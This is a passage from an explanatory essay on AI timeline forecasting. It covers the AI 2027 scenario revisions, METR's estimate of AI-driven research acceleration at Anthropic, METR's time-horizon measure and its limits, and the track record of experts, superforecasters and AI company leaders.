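The forecasts in the table are not fully comparable for another reason. Until August, the authors had not agreed on whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. They then chose the second, so a government-imposed pause would leave their later forecasts untested. By that time they had also published AI 2040, which recommends a slowdown.

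### METR's estimate at Anthropic

Several kinds of evidence influenced the November revision, most importantly METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that month. The report tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI development inside Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The news site Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures.

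METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

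If progress is 90 per cent faster and AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this figure to calculate that reality was five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In February, the same measure had been further behind the scenario than any other.

Speeding up overall progress this much requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training, and AI mainly helps with the algorithms. If algorithms and training compute each normally supply half of the progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour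 and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. The faster pace also uses up easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the necessary increase is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported an increase of about twelvefold. In August, Kokotajlo had used a figure of two for coding alone.

That discrepancy helps explain why the report surprised the forecasters so much. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, since people at the AI companies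 had been saying for some time that their private information pointed this way.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and Cotra notes that the missing parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. The public figures also depend on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of Anthropic's scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI still accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold, close to the top of Greenblatt's range.

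METR has little reason to exaggerate on Anthropic's behalf, since it took no payment and has criticised the company's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

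### The November forecast

After the report, every author of the November update expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed the work down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
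| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's figure, and the model that produced them had just failed badly. If the model's structure is wrong, those simulations may have matched for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion, and they published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent.

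The other methods are simpler, but most of them use data from Anthropic, so those would probably all be wrong if Anthropic's measurements were misleading or its recent progress were unusual. Most also leave out any further acceleration from AI, which would make their dates too late.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. That acceleration depends on whether the feedback loop of AI improving AI can sustain itself without more computing power. AI 2027 needs both early automation and continued acceleration, because its superhuman AI researcher appears only a few months before superintelligence.

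### On schedule, or constantly rescheduled?

The case for AI 2027 is strong by the standards of AI forecasting. Its technical steps have come in the expected order so far, from unreliable agents to coding automation and then faster AI research. Its overall pace was off by a quarter to a third, while the researchers surveyed in 2016 were off by 25 years on the Putnam. After later revisions, the forecast year for a superhuman AI researcher is now the same as in the original April 2025 story.

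But that person would have agreed with the forecasters by ignoring most of what they learned in between. In August, Lifland's median for the automated coder was January 2030. By November he expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027, so his forecast had moved by at least two years in under three months. His August range was very wide, with a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder before June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The change is consistent with that range, and forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence. But it means that their medians were a poor guide to what they would believe a few months later, and that dates for the later milestones are not yet reliable.

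Progress also varied widely between measures. Revenue was ahead of the story, bug-fixing scores rose at a fifth of the predicted rate, and AI's effect on research went from far behind to apparently ahead. A uniform slowdown to 75 per cent of the predicted pace would not produce that pattern. The political predictions did worse than the technical ones. For example, the predicted merger of Chinese AI projects has not happened. Much of the story's ending depends on politics.

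The authors also did most of the grading themselves, and the predictions they have graded so far are the easier ones. Many of the predictions for 2025 and 2026 extended trends that were already visible. The scenario places the theft of a leading model in February 2027 and the superhuman coder in March, with the superhuman AI researcher and the committee's decision later that year.

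## How well have trends and forecasters predicted AI so far?

The best argument that AI can be predicted rests on measurements that have changed smoothly for years. Developers can forecast one of these, a language model's loss, before they train the model. The loss L measures how badly the model predicts text. It falls as the computing power C used in training grows, roughly as L = c + a × C^(−b), and developers estimate a, b and c from small models. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

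But a low loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so forecasters have relied more on METR's time horizons, which measure ability directly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, gave 170 tasks, mostly in software, to AI models and skilled people. One of the shortest, picking out the file most likely to contain a password, takes a few seconds. A harder one, speeding up a trading program by writing code for graphics chips, takes about eight hours. Software scored every answer. The researchers estimated how long the tasks take people from more than 800 timed attempts totaling 2,529 hours.

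They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent. Kwa and colleagues found that models had 80 per cent success on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon, which gives a k of about 0.86. On this curve, a model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks.

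The best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of roughly an hour. The time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential trend explained 98 per cent of the variation between them.

### Steady growth at the wrong rate

If the time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have grown from one hour to about seven hours in the 20 months to November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Growth from one hour to 27 is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At the old rate, the time horizon would have reached 27 hours in about December 2027. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the current doubling time is about 3.6 months.

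The comparison is rough because METR now uses a new set of tasks. An earlier change of tasks, in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. It also cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

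Extrapolating the trend correctly predicted that growth would continue, which was not obvious in advance. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* proposed an S-curve as a competing explanation of the same data. The best time horizon was then about five hours and has since grown roughly fivefold. Growth may still level off, but anyone who expected it to during 2026 was wrong.

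In their main projection, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in late 2029, with an 80 per cent range from late 2028 to early 2031. They saw about a 50 per cent chance of this happening in 2027 or early 2028 if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. They had less confidence in the faster trend because it rested on only six models, but it now looks like the better guide.

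Errors in the growth rate affect the forecast much more than errors in the starting point. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving a model's estimated time horizon would delay the one-month milestone by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. METR measures the rate better than the starting point. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. By contrast, a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, even a precise measurement of the past rate is useful for prediction only if the rate stays the same, and this rate changed.

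### What the time horizon leaves out

A tenfold increase in the time horizon does not always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are not much harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that the growth was exponential, and all the growth since March 2025 has been above this easy range.

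The tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up most clearly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not have sped up elsewhere. METR's November update included some tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. After testing Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

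Real work may be even harder for AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times the length of the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google.

Part of that gap may come from differences in whose work is timed. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software, because the staff already knew the code. METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people without that knowledge. If OpenAI's figures are based on its own researchers, adjusting for this difference could reduce the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold. That would still be a large gap, and Naam found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more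 slowly between June and October than the estimates did.

The measure may stop making sense for very long tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that few tasks need a year of continuous thought. Most year-long software projects consist of many shorter tasks that a team can share. If AI can reliably complete two-week tasks and divide up projects well, it might complete a project of almost any length. Dividing up the work can be hard, though, and Cotra doubts that this will fully succeed.

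These problems make it hard to predict the date of a wider milestone from a time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Kwa and colleagues note that AI able to do every task a human expert can do would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend would have to bend upwards before such a system arrived, and the trend does not show when that would happen.

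A forecast can also go wrong when the trend holds. Suppose a milestone requires a one-month time horizon in both programming and research judgement. Programming starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, while judgement starts at one hour and doubles every seven months. Programming would reach the required horizon in about nine months, but judgement would take more than four years. A forecast based only on programming would therefore put the milestone more than three years too early. The time horizon for programming also can't be used to predict whether AI will master judgement before or after, say, household robotics.

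### The record before there was a trend

For most of AI's history, forecasters had no measurement like this to extend. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 past predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open, and that experts' dates were hard to tell apart from other people's. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. They concluded that experts' dates deserved little trust and that everyone should be much less certain.

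The comparison of experts with other people rested on a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts found that a column in the spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When AI Impacts sorted the predictions again, people who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

The collection was also a biased sample, because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to say so publicly than someone who expects it in 200 years. AI Impacts found that public predictions were earlier than the answers similar people gave in surveys. This bias could explain some of the clustering at 15 to 25 years.

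The study is still good evidence that people made confident predictions with little basis, but it does not show that all of those predictions were wrong. Someone who said in 2012 that human-level AI was 20 years away could still turn out to be right in 2032.

### Who came closest recently

Recent forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He concludes that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months to come true would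 have done well.

In March 2025, for example, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. AI was not writing that much across the software industry by that autumn, but by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Todd's figures for other forecasters and for himself include these:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
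| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

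Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts an 8.6 per cent chance, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI reached that standard in July 2025. Todd gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list by December 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

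Todd attributes many of his errors to uncertainty about the trend. In early 2025, he could not tell whether AI would continue at the faster pace it had shown since 2024 or return to its long-run average, so he often guessed halfway between the two. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. A small rise from 2 to 4 per cent is a doubling, and three more doublings bring the score to 32 per cent.

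Forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. This somewhat supports the view that economic effects will arrive slowly.

Todd's comparison covers a short period. Many of its measures rose because reinforcement learning worked well on checkable tasks, so they are not separate tests of a forecaster's skill. Someone who always predicts fast progress will do well when progress is fast. Company leaders may also have done better because they had private information and controlled some of the spending that made their predictions come true.

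Forecasts of even faster progress proved wrong during the same period. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's original estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2 hours 18 minutes.

### A median of 2050

People who have underestimated AI in the short run may still give reasonable dates for broader milestones, but their record is a reason to check those dates closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five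 times as much to run as human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

Multiplying by the 80 per cent to account for the condition gives roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only around 2057. These figures are approximate because the published ones are medians of many people's answers, not one person's forecast.

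Questions about what a panel will agree on also need careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected an earlier report after readers objected to its interpretation of such questions. If forecasters expect 25 per cent of a panel to choose a scenario, they may mean that a quarter of its members will certainly choose it, or that there is a one-in-four chance that all of them will. Only the second means there is a 25 per cent chance that the panel will judge the scenario to have come true.

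The panel's forecasts of time horizons suggest that many members expected a sharp slowdown. At the start of the survey, the best time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, which matches the long-run rate. But the median expert did not expect a horizon of eight hours until 2030. Reaching eight hours by the middle of that year would require a doubling only about every 21 months from the start of the survey.

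On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, just short of the panel's forecast for December. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours by early 2027.

The slowdown could still happen, but the panel had no sign of it in METR's data, so their dates for AGI are probably somewhat late. It is harder to say by how much, because the definition requires AI to do well in every non-physical occupation, including those where the work is hard to check. The superforecasters gave earlier dates than the experts for both the eight-hour time horizon and AGI, even though Todd found that the superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than the experts had.

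### Which disagreements are about evidence

Some forecasts differ because they define the predicted event differently. Sarma and colleagues, who used AI models to draft most of their review and checked the results themselves, distinguish three events a forecast may refer to: AI becomes able to do the work, organisations start using it for that work, and society is transformed as a result. One person can expect the first in 2030 and the last in 2060 without contradiction.

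Other disagreements remain when everyone uses the same definition. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, at the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They identify three main questions:

- Can developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging current systems, or do they need a different approach?
- How quickly will organisations adopt AI once it can do the work?
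- How quickly will AI's abilities grow once it can help to improve itself?

Different kinds of evidence can help answer each of these questions. Longer time horizons mostly help show whether current methods will be enough, while measurements like METR's at Anthropic help show how quickly AI can improve itself. The second question, about adoption, does not affect the date of AGI if AGI is defined purely by ability. Two people who disagree about hospitals' use of AI may therefore agree on when AI will be able to diagnose patients.

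Sarma and colleagues also found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. They regard this agreement as a stronger signal than any one method, but it is only somewhat stronger, because survey respondents and traders read the same news about the same benchmarks. The review warns that few of the field's forecasts have come due, which makes it hard to tell which forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.

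### How to state a forecast without a fixed sequence

A forecast can be useful without committing to one path, but it first needs to give a range. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance that it would be above 40. After METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, she decided that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original median and far below her revised guess, although the new tasks may be harder than the old ones.

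Ranges also show where people disagree. In August 2026, the early ends of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ranges for the automated coder were five months apart, but Kokotajlo gave it a 90 per cent chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland's date for the same probability was about 40 years later. They agreed that it could come very soon and disagreed mainly about how long it might take if something went wrong. Their medians were about two years apart, so comparing only those would miss most of the disagreement.

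A forecast should also state its conditions. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how the dates would change under different policies, to help people choose between those policies. METR (2025) tried a related method with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect if AI achieved certain hypothetical results. Comparing two people's answers shows whether they disagree only about AI achieving those results or about what would follow if it did. Even a perfect test of AI's abilities would not settle a disagreement about what would follow.

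Finally, the forecaster should name early signs that would change the forecast. Greenblatt did this with the eight-hour time horizon, and when it did not appear, he concluded that progress was not as fast as it could have been. Vague signs are much less useful. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering slower forecasts once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Cotra's examples from early 2026 include two projects that would each take people weeks or months, a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer). Whether those count depends on how good the result must be and how precisely someone has to specify the project.

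The table shows when METR would report a one-month time horizon (167 hours) for three doubling times. AI needs about 2.6 more doublings to get there from 27 hours. The table also shows how the dates would change if a new set of tasks raised or lowered the 27-hour figure by a factor of 2.3, the size of the possible error that ErnestScribbler found.

| Doubling time | Revised down to 12 hours | Stays at 27 hours | Revised up to 62 hours |
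|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest) | January 2028 | September 2027 | April 2027 |
| 4.2 months (average since March 2025) | March 2028 | October 2027 | May 2027 |
| 7 months (2019–2025) | February 2029 | June 2028 | September 2027 |

Turning these dates into probabilities takes judgement. One reasonable forecast would be:

- Event: METR reports that a public AI model has a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 167 hours on software tasks with checkable answers.
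- Conditions: no government or agreement between companies deliberately slows AI, and METR continues to measure time horizons in a similar way.
- Range: a 10 per cent chance by April 2027, 50 per cent by October 2027 and 85 per cent by February 2029. The other 15 per cent allows for a slowdown greater than any in the table.
- Early sign: the best time horizon in late May 2027. It should be about 86 hours if it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but only about 49 hours if the doubling time returns to seven months. A figure near 49 would move the median into 2028.

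If Congress passed a pause in March 2027, the forecast would remain untested. If METR changed its tasks again, the forecaster could compare the same models' results on the old and new tasks before deciding whether progress had really slowed.

The forecaster can link this milestone to another without assuming which comes first. Suppose she gives a 60 per cent chance that the one-month time horizon arrives by the end of 2027. If it does, she gives a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, and if it does not, 20 per cent. Her overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 38 per cent. The 20 per cent includes futures in which AI takes over research before METR reports a one-month time horizon, perhaps because managing many short tasks well is enough. If 2027 ends without a one-month time horizon, she can lower her estimate to 20 per cent without abandoning a whole timetable.
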